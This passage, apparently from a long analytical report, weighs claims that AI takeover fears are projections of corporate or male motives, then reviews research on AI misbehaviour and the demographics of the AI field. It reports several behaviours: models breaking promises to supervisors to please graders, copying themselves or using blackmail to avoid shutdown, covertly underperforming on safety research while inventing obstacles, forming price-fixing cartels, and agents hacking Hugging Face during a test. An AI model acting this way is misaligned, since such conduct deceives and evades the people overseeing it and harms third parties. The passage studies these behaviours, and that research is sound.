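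That example also answers Chiang's puzzle about insight. The strawberry picker might well stop and ask whether its plan was good, but it would judge the plan by the number of strawberries and find it excellent. Chiang himself had described the same thing in companies whose managers could see the harm they did and carried on because nothing rewarded them for stopping.

Alexander argues that the likeness does not show the fear is unfounded. He points out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, yet nobody infers that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. Although he does not take the example further, stars are also evidence that fusion works. If corporations really do resemble the strawberry picker, they are likewise some evidence that such a thing can exist.

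Alexander then turns to projection, which he is reluctant to diagnose in his own patients unless he knows them very well. When a woman says she thinks her husband hates their children, an amateur may decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and then be shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. Anyone who looks for resemblances will find some. For example, one could claim that Watson and Crick saw themselves in the two intertwined strands of DNA because they worked closely together.

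Alexander also disputes the history. The theory came from Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Older evidence supports him. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, quotes a 1951 lecture in Manchester in which Alan Turing said that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Bostrom proposed the paper-clip machine in 2003, a year before Facebook existed.

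Finally, Alexander compares Chiang's argument to one about Hollywood. Many film stars speak out about global warming, and some terrible things go on in Hollywood, but that doesn't mean global warming is a projection of the stars' own failings.

### How much the reply answers

The reply is strong against the claim about billionaires, because people without a company to project from reached the same conclusion as Musk. He may still be projecting, but Chiang offers no evidence of that beyond the resemblance. Musk's money may have helped to spread the idea, but that is a separate matter.

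Alexander accepts the claim about firms but hardly addresses the claim about priorities. Several of his readers complained about this in the comments, and one wrote that Chiang's argument "is really about capitalism, not AI". They were partly right, but Chiang did say that the fears come from technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue and not from a real threat, so Alexander had something to refute. Even so, a reader could set aside that claim and still agree with Chiang that Google needed more attention from regulators than it was getting.

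The Hollywood comparison fails here because harassment in film studios has no effect on the climate, whereas the companies Chiang criticised are among those that build AI. If film stars also ran the oil industry, their attitude to other people's welfare would matter to global warming. A company's habit of breaking things and apologising later is relevant to how carefully it would build a superintelligence, though not to whether superintelligence is possible.

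### Turning the comparison round

Some researchers who fear an AI takeover also compare AI with corporations, but draw the opposite conclusion from Chiang's. Bengio's 2023 blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, gives the fullest version. It suggests seeing a corporation as a kind of artificial intelligence whose parts are people. Society wants the corporation to provide useful things without doing harm, but that is hard to specify, so society tells it to maximise profit within the law. The corporation then looks for ways to follow that instruction literally while defeating its purpose. It may even lobby to change the law, which Bengio likens to an AI tampering with its own reward.

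One of Bengio's examples is a company that pollutes and pays the fine. Suppose that dumping waste saves a factory $10 million, that the fine is $30 million and that inspectors catch one offender in five. The expected fine is $6 million, so the factory dumps. If the government doubles the rate of detection, the expected fine rises to $12 million and the factory stops. But if the owners then get twice as good at hiding the waste, dumping pays again. The rule works only as long as the regulator keeps up, which is why he expects more powerful corporations to find more loopholes.

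He then asks readers to imagine an AI system that is smarter than the largest corporation and doesn't need people to carry out its actions. The lack of people may matter more than the intelligence, because a manager can refuse an order, a clerk can talk to a journalist, and a workforce can go on strike. Chiang says that capitalism erodes people's judgment, but even he doesn't say that it removes it completely. So if firms do harm by pursuing one measure even with people inside them who can resist, a more capable system that pursued one measure without those people would be more worrying.

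Russell has made the same comparison. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he told the Financial Times, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He said people gave the industry the fixed objective of maximising profit, and it has outwitted the rest of humanity. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) applies the point to the whole economy, arguing that even if every firm paid for the damage it caused, the economy would still roughly maximise material wealth, which is only one of the things people value. Slides from UC Berkeley CHAI (2025), an AI safety research centre, quote a 2019 forecast by the researcher Paul Christiano. He expected corporations with powerful optimisation to keep delivering value "as measured by profit" until this mostly meant manipulating consumers and capturing regulators.

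These researchers have noticed the likeness between AI and corporations, but their argument does not depend on it, as Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot shows.

The comparison is also partly reassuring. Bengio concedes that profit works "reasonably well" as a stand-in for what people want, and that antitrust and environmental laws have curbed some of the worst corporate behaviour. But those laws came after the harm, so they have the same weakness as Pinker's accident statistics. Real firms also fit the comparison less closely than either side needs. Boards quarrel and managers look after their own bonuses, so a company may not really maximise anything, which would make it a weaker guide to a machine that does.

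### When the company's goal becomes the machine's

Firms can also give their goals to machines. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested the effect of doing this on eight language models. Each acted as a financial assistant for a fictional manufacturer and reviewed documents that contained an ambiguous warning sign. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that they remained below the reporting threshold. Each model was tested with and without a paragraph telling it that its main objective was to maximise profitability. The paragraph also asked it to avoid both needless alarms and missed risks.

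Adding it raised the share of judgments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and cut recommendations to inform the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models nearly always acknowledged the risk in their reasoning but were less likely to act on it, much like Chiang's managers. Three of the eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, were almost unaffected, so the effect isn't inevitable.

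In a follow-up experiment that complicates the label "capitalism", So removed the warning against needless alarms and varied the goal. Telling models to maximise profit made them 8.3 points more permissive, and telling them to maximise efficiency made them 9.7 points more permissive. Telling them to put safety first made almost no difference. The managers of a state-owned factory would also want efficiency, so the trouble seems to come from almost any business target and would probably remain if private ownership were abolished.

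Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated businesses, has observed behaviour closer to that of the strawberry monopolist. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of one set of simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a model that recognised that price-fixing might break American antitrust law and later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. Training can reduce this behaviour, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.8, colluded less than its predecessors and also made less money. A company that chose the better-behaved model might therefore fall behind a competitor that didn't.

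### Rivals

Chiang's essay is about what firms do to everyone else, but much of the work since 2025 is about what AI firms do to each other. Russell told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that the head of one of the biggest AI companies was frightened of a machine running amok but couldn't slow down, because rivals would overtake the company. If that is accurate, this person has insight but can't act on it because of the competition.

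*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of even a very large disaster need not deter competitors, because the disaster would hit all of them whoever caused it. Suppose the first company to launch a powerful system earns 20, and any launch carries a 10% chance of a disaster that costs every company 100.

- A company that launches first can expect 20 − 10 = 10.
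- A company that waits while its rival launches can expect 0 − 10 = −10.

Launching is better by 20. If the disaster is a loss of 1,000 instead, the figures are −80 and −100, and launching is still better by 20, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the comparison. It does matter if waiting would prevent the launch altogether, because 0 is much better than −80. In this example, then, the choice depends on whether a company believes that its rival would go ahead regardless.

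Other models are less bleak. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance. The firms can race perpetually when the risk is low, but not when it is high. However, they find it harder to hold back when they can hide what their systems can do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of players chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of a step and a half, which also had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe move added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite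 for risk would predict their choices. In a later analysis of 338 players, the best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move the opponent had just made. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, though that evidence is weaker.

This analysis was exploratory, and the players risked only their own winnings, not everyone's. Still, the result fits Chiang's claim about firms better than his claim about billionaires. If position and the rival's last move matter more than temperament, replacing Musk with someone more moderate might not change much.

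Competition doesn't always make things worse. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, a company that stopped its chatbot from making things up would gain a large advantage. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to fix everyday failures, but much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models AI agents that divert computing power to tasks their owners never authorised. The more they divert, the more valuable the computing power left for useful work becomes, which draws them back to authorised tasks. Using plausible numbers, Pinter finds relatively little diversion "for now", but those numbers came from AI models.

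Rivalry between states, as well as capitalism, drives the AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that American and Chinese officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. That pressure would remain in Chiang's Danish world unless its countries also trusted each other.

### The greater danger

Chiang restated his claim about priorities in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, a 2023 New Yorker essay that compared AI to the management consultancy McKinsey. The essay describes the doomsday scenario as "A.I.-supercharged corporations destroying the environment and the working class" and treats the paper clips as a distraction.

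In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in several AI cases, updates the idea for 2026. He argues that AI could corrode democracy without malfunctioning and without anyone meaning harm. He borrows the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of a mechanical tomato harvester that worked so well that growers who couldn't afford one went out of business. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. Butterick fears that AI companies will replace workers on a far larger scale and then supply their basic needs, leaving them unable to threaten a strike and without an independent income.

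That could happen whether or not a takeover is possible, and it could also make one more likely. A corporation is restrained partly by workers who can refuse orders, and Bengio's imagined AI has no such restraint. A firm that replaces those workers with AI loses some of this restraint and becomes a little more like the AI Bengio imagines.

Experts don't clearly rank one danger above the other. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the average estimate was 18% for the concentration of power, 16.6% for competition between developers and about 17% for misaligned AI. The margins of error are much wider than the gaps between these figures.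 With practical, affordable countermeasures, the estimates fell to 11% for concentrated power, 7% for competition and 9% for misalignment. If anything, this favours Chiang, because it suggests that concentrated power would be the hardest of the three risks to reduce.

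## What tests of AI systems say about projected motives

Pinker traced the imagined machine's lust for power to male primates, and Chiang traced it to companies. If either is right, a real machine should show no such motive unless somebody put it there. When Pinker wrote, there was little evidence to check this against. Some AI systems now cheat on tests, deceive their supervisors or resist shutdown, and researchers disagree about why.

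### The chatbot that copied itself

In July 2025, Hinton told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot that found out researchers were going to replace it and copied itself onto another server. He took this to mean that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares his story with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

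According to the essay, the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy and that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email saying that the company was dropping that goal and shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself. The essay concludes that the chatbot cared about the shutdown only because a human had told it to.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari tells a similar story in which GPT-4 hires a human to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots, and claims to have poor eyesight. Here too, according to the essay, researchers told the model to hire someone, gave it a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track. OpenAI left those details out of its published account. The essay suggests that companies may like such stories because they make a product seem powerful by making it frightening.

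The essay is persuasive about how the stories became exaggerated as people retold them, but less so about what the copying test showed. The instructions it quotes are about renewable energy, and none of them is to value the chatbot's own survival. Copying itself was a means to the renewable energy goal. Hinton made much the same point when the essayist questioned him. The title of Apollo's paper, *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming*, claims an ability and leaves the models' motives open. Hinton also said that he had taken the story from a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, so the test examined in the essay may not be the one he had in mind.

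The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the subgoal argument misunderstands intelligence, since a person going to get coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks that only something with a body it must constantly maintain could care about surviving, whereas nothing a chatbot says affects whether it continues to exist.

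Whether a machine really wants something matters less than what makes it act as if it does. Di Paolo may be right about caring, but the coffee robot disabled its off switch with no goal except getting coffee. Mitchell conceded that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was only playing a role.

### Three explanations

A model that cheats on a test or resists correction without being told to may do so because it helps with its task, as disabling the switch helped the coffee robot. If so, the behaviour should depend on the task. The model would resist shutdown while the job was unfinished, but not once the job was done or somebody else could finish it.

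Training may also have rewarded the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model huge numbers of tasks, score its attempts automatically with a program called a grader, and adjust the model to make whatever scored well more likely. If this training is the cause, the behaviour should increase as training goes on and change with the model's estimate of what the grader will score highly.

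Or the model may be imitating text it was trained on. In pretraining, an earlier stage, it learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, some of it about AIs that lie to their makers. When a developer later tells the model it is an AI, it may act like the AIs in that text. If so, adding or removing such text should change the model's behaviour, even if the tasks and rewards stay the same.

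### What the grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo and OpenAI, tested the reward explanation on OpenAI's model o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions that OpenAI had saved at different points in a training run without any safety training. When the developers' wishes match the grader's criteria, a model that serves the developers behaves identically to one that serves the grader, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. The researchers therefore made the wishes and the criteria differ.

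The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents never described how an AI had responded, so the model had no example to imitate. Each copy then got a coding job in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job.

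| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents said that honesty would score well, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one, so training had not simply made the model more dishonest. In one record, which the researchers say they picked for effect, the late version writes that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure. After concluding that the grader only runs tests on the code, it makes the promise and breaks it.

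Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the late version had become more responsive to authority in general. They repeated the procedure with trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four authorities against one another: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the results of contests among the other three changed much less. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others.

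They also tested two models that another safety group, Redwood Research, had trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. The training raised the grader's influence on one model from 33 to 86 percentage points, and on the other from 2 to 15.

The model has a motive, at least in the sense that changing its beliefs about what the grader wants changes what it does. This motive is more like the attitude of a student who learns only what will be in the exam, and has little in common with Pinker's alpha male. People who worry about AI takeover, including Joe Carlsmith in 2023, had described it in advance, so they cannot have got all their ideas about machine motives by looking at themselves.

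The evidence comes from a single training run, though, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also doesn't distinguish between treating reward as an end and treating it as a means to something else, so part of what it measures could be a subgoal. The result may not hold for other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may be different, or the model may not have absorbed the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues had warned that it would be hard to tell which explanation was right on a new model.

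### How an unrewarded habit spreads

All of this can happen without a developer intending it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to reinforcement learning. The equation implies that a trait becomes more common if it tends to occur with success, even if nobody rewards the trait itself.

Suppose half of a model's attempts involve considering what the grader will check, and these succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 40% of the time. If each round of training weights the two kinds of attempt by their success rates, the share that involves considering the grader rises from 50% to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20) = 60% after one round, and to about 69% after two.

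In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Training reinforces a puzzle-specific trick only when that kind of puzzle comes up, whereas working out what the grader checks can help on every kind. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team has tested it on real training set-ups.

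If this account is right, the builders' personalities hardly matter. A gentle and modest team that scored its model on thousands of varied tasks with imperfect graders could still produce a model that aims to score well with the grader. This counts against explaining the machine's motives by the character of rich men, but it fits Chiang's claim that firms also go wrong by pursuing a single measure of success.

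Reward can also spread good habits. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes how OpenAI added to its usual training a small amount that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some on deception and some on subjects the extra training had not covered.

### From high scores to a takeover

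Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026, in the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the text. His argument starts from the behaviour that Højmark's team measured. He says that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

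Christiano's main example is the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, which hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano says the agents were trying to get a good mark in a cybersecurity test.

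By Christiano's own account, the incident at Hugging Face lacked two features of a takeover attempt: the agents did not see people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to seize control. Critics say people project exactly these motives onto AI systems. Christiano expects that a system which keeps running into restrictions will come to treat them, and the people who impose them, as obstacles to its score. This is the same reasoning as in the coffee robot example, with a score as the goal instead of coffee. It is plausible, but the agents at Hugging Face had not begun to see people this way.

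Redwood Research also points out that a motive need not be a long-term goal. Rewarding a model for picking up trash during training may strengthen a circuit that makes it grab any trash nearby. Such a model has no long-term plan to rid the world of trash.

The best evidence that cheating does not quickly lead to general malice comes from Anthropic. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, called Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them broken or impossible. It cheated on graded tasks, often creatively. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It stopped refusing only when the researchers made the situation look like a graded task.

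How reassuring this is depends on how much of an AI agent's future work will look like a graded task. If companies check that work automatically, a lot of it might.

Christiano admits that any number for the risk is a subjective opinion. He puts the risk at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can, and hopes they won't. In September, according to Infobae, he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

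### Stories in the training data

Some bad behaviour has little to do with tasks or rewards. In February 2024, users found that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot would act like a tyrant if they called it SupremacyAGI and complained about having to worship it. It threatened one user with "pain, torture, and death" and ordered them to kneel, according to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*. Microsoft fixed the problem within days. A model that has only been pretrained has no character of its own and continues whatever text it is given, so it learns to play many roles. Copilot's users had in effect prompted it to play a well-known one from science fiction.

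Training a model on a narrow topic can change its outlook on unrelated ones. Astral Codex Ten describes one follow-up to a 2025 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues. Researchers trained a model to give the 19th-century names of birds, and it then behaved like a person of that century in other ways too. It asserted that a woman's proper place is in the home, although the bird training included nothing about women. Adam had found engineers' assumptions in facts they typed into Cyc by hand, whereas this model had absorbed 19th-century assumptions about gender from its earlier training text, and training on bird names brought them out.

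In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether text about AI shapes how an AI behaves. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, such as the computer HAL. The removed documents made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's.

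The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was bad but useful to an AI with its own aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The other scenarios tested whether the effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
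|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training text does affect a model's behaviour, but unevenly. Adding stories of bad AIs raised the rate of bad choices by six points on familiar scenarios and had no effect on the others. Adding stories of good AIs lowered it by 36 points on the familiar scenarios and 34 on the others. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% are weak evidence of a bad inclination, whereas a rate of 9% is unlikely to come from chance. The filtered model's results are harder to interpret, because it was trained on so little text about AI that it may not have recognised what made the bad choice tempting.

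Later training did not erase the benefit. All four models went through the same instruction and safety training. When they were then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary one. But the model trained on stories about bad AIs now also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because a fault is easier to train away once a model has learned to represent it. The harm lasted only in some variants, where the team added the bad stories late in pretraining. Tice and colleagues did not use the kind of reinforcement learning that produced the grader-pleasing o3, so their experiment does not show whether the benefit of good stories would survive it.

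The text that models read can also change how they respond to the threat of shutdown. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that a team led by Chloe Li had models read documents explaining the reasons for their intended values before training them on examples. In scenarios where an AI agent learns it will be shut down and could use blackmail or espionage to prevent it, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. The models had often justified the harm by appealing to self-preservation, but after reading the documents they tended to accept that they would end.

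The subgoal explanation could still be right, since it never ruled out that something else might outweigh the reason to survive. Højmark and colleagues cite a paper whose title states what the explanation predicts: *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. But if a few documents can outweigh the reason to survive, that reason is weaker in these models than in the coffee robot.

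Rewards and stories may also work together. A model that learns to cheat might infer from its training text that it is a bad AI, and then misbehave in other ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which rewarded cheating led to wider misbehaviour. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the association between cheating and being bad. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good conduct, and found that they did not prevent wider misbehaviour. Researchers do not yet know how far stories can change what a model learns from its rewards.

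### Whose stories

If stories about AI shape how models behave, so do the assumptions of the people who write them. A group that imagined AI as a tyrant, for whatever reason, could make real systems slightly more tyrannical by publishing enough about it. The critics would be right about where the fear came from, but the group's writing would also have made the fear better founded. Their complaint about who tells the stories would then concern AI safety as well as fairness.

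However, the text that Tice and colleagues removed ranged from science fiction to safety researchers' technical papers about scheming machines, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. An AI model wrote the test scenarios from blog posts, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety, and one came from *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how AI might take over. The experiment therefore measures whether models do what safety researchers fear, and might miss faults that a critic like Crawford would look for.

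A case from 2026 shows how hard it is to infer a model's motives from its behavior. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matching tasks presented as work on capabilities. The model also reported obstacles that did not exist. Sabotage of safety research is a key element of *AI 2027*, and some observers were alarmed. Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model finds such tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse them openly. The behavior might also have come from texts the model read about AIs that sabotage safety research. Retraining the model without those texts would test that, but it would be enormously expensive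 at the scale of GPT-6.

None of these experiments compares stories by who wrote them, which is the comparison most needed to test the critique. Researchers could train matching small models on takeover stories from different sources, such as essays by technology executives and the labour papers that sided with Capek's Robots, and see whether the models behave differently. If they did not, the plot would matter more than the writer's class or sex.

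The remedy that has worked best so far is adding examples of AI behaving well, which helped far more than removing examples of AI behaving badly. This doesn't require anyone to stop warning about AI, and the good examples did not hide the danger. In many of them, the AI considers doing the wrong thing and then decides against it.

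## Who writes, signs and gets quoted

Critics describe the people who build AI and the people who warn about it as one narrow group of affluent Western men. Demographic counts can confirm or refute much of this description. Several organisations have attempted such counts, though far more carefully for the people who build AI than for those who warn about it.

### Women in the AI workforce

Until recently, the usual estimate was that women made up 22% of AI professionals. Cave and colleagues compared that with the 8% they found among AI professionals on screen. In August 2026, LinkedIn published newer figures covering about 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other companies, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026). The Persistent reports that LinkedIn counts a company as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs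 are explicitly about AI.

Other counts are fairly close to this, although each covers different people. The World Economic Forum's *Can AI fix the gender gap in STEM?* (2025) comes closest to directly updating the old 22% figure. It reports that women made up 29.4% of the LinkedIn members who listed AI engineering skills in 2025, up from 23.5% in 2018.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses a stricter test, covering people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. Women made up 28% of them in the United States in 2025, 27% in Britain and 17.5% in Japan, and the share has stayed flat since 2010 in almost every country. The Forum's rising figures and Stanford's flat ones can both be right, because adding a skill to a profile is much easier than publishing a paper.

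The highest American figure also comes from LinkedIn. Stanford HAI's separate chapter on jobs uses it to put women at 34.3% of the country's "AI talent". *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (Axios, 2026) reports that women got only 26% of new AI jobs in the United States in 2025, compared with half of new jobs elsewhere. LinkedIn probably defines AI talent more broadly than AI jobs; if the definitions were the same, women's share would be falling. The most precise estimate anyone can give of women's share is roughly between a quarter and a third.

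The average doesn't show the large difference between jobs. The table's LinkedIn figures come from Axios for data annotators and from *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* (Burleigh, 2026) for the other jobs. Annotators label the examples that AI systems learn from. Many AI labs use the title "member of technical staff" for people who do both research and engineering.

| Job | Women's share | Typical annual pay |
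|---|---|---|
| Data annotator | about 50% | $51,000 |
| Member of technical staff | 18% | $245,000 |
| Head of AI | 20% | $236,000 |
| Director of AI | 26% | $300,000 |

Women hold 13% of the technical executive posts at AI companies. Annotators also help to make AI, but they don't decide what a company builds or speak for it. So the critics' claim about sex is right about the people with influence, and it is more accurate the more influence they have.

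### AI and the rest of computing

The rest of computing looks mostly the same, so none of this tells us much about AI in particular. In 2023 women earned 24% of new American bachelor's degrees in information and communication technology and 27% of the PhDs, according to Stanford HAI. The averages across the countries it covers were 22% and 29%. American AI authors are therefore about as likely to be women as new American computing PhDs are. According to the World Economic Forum, women are 28.2% of workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

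It is unclear whether AI firms have unusually few women executives. LinkedIn puts women's share at 13% in the AI industry and about 19% outside it, which suggests that AI firms do worse. But the World Economic Forum finds that women hold only 12.2% of the most senior posts in science and technology generally, which suggests that AI firms are typical of their field. The definitions differ, and the gap disappears under the second comparison, so it is weak evidence that AI firms are unusual.

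The critique uses the make-up of the field to explain a fear. Database programmers come from much the same pool as AI researchers, but nobody accuses them of fearing an apex predator. A critic could reply that all of computing has a masculine culture, and that only AI gives the men in it something to fear. That is possible, but the evidence would then have to come from what these men write, because a head count can't show whether they are afraid.

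### Degrees, pay and countries

Statistics on class are scarcer and mostly concern education and pay. In Stanford HAI's data, 42% of American AI authors and inventors have a PhD and another 34% have a master's degree. Education also significantly affects who gets hired for AI jobs, especially at the highest levels, according to CIO Dive. Burleigh reports that American AI job advertisements offer an average of about $177,000 a year, compared with about $80,000 for other jobs.

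These people are affluent by most standards, but they are not the billionaires Crawford had in mind. The difference matters for her argument because someone earning $245,000 a year has a boss, can lose the job, and may well worry about being replaced by the AI they are building. These figures also don't show what kind of family anyone grew up in, so we can't use them to distinguish inherited privilege from a well-paid skill.

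"Western" needs more qualification than "male". Stanford HAI identifies about 523,000 AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, not including China. The United States has 42% of them, and India is second with about 50,000, ahead of Germany and Britain. Another count covers the 95 most notable AI models released in 2025. American organisations contributed to 50 of these and Chinese organisations to 30. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. A theory that Western men project their motives onto machines explains little about the Chinese models, almost a third of the total, unless Chinese engineers have the same motives, and then those motives aren't particularly Western.

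"White" is also not quite accurate. Compared with university teachers in general, American computing faculty include disproportionately few Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people, and disproportionately few women of any group except Asian women. Asian men are overrepresented. McCorduck's phrase, "white or Asian" male intelligence, describes this better than Crawford's.

The effective altruism movement, which has supplied AI safety with many of its recruits, has roughly the same proportion of men as the AI workforce. About two thirds of the more than 3,500 respondents to a 2022 survey of the movement by the research group Rethink Priorities were men, and about three quarters were white. According to LinkedIn, men make up between 65% and 75% of AI talent in most countries.

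### Three public statements

Three short texts have done more than any academic paper to show the public who is worried about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. DAME objected at the time that it was hard to take seriously anything signed by Musk and Yang. It also complained that AI newsletters hardly ever mention scholars who study AI and colonialism, and named several. Two of them, Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, worked at DeepMind, so the industry employed some of the scholars its commentators ignored.

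Two months later the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, along with Hinton and Bengio.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed once more, but the heads of the three companies did not. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

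The famous names are a poor guide to the sex or class of the tens of thousands of people below them on the lists, but they do suggest that interests affected who signed what. The leaders of the three companies signed the one text that committed them to nothing, and didn't sign the two that would have stopped their work. Self-interest easily explains this pattern. A man who sees his own ruthlessness in the machine ought to be at least as keen to ban it as to deplore it, so projection doesn't explain why they signed only the first. These men may also sincerely believe both that the danger is real and that a ban would hand the technology to somebody worse, as the unnamed company head whom Russell described seemed to.

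The critics' description also fits the 2025 statement much less well than the earlier two. Two of its signatories, Bannon and the Duchess of Sussex, have very little in common, and neither is in or near the technology industry. If the fear began in a small circle, it has since spread beyond it.

### The academic literature

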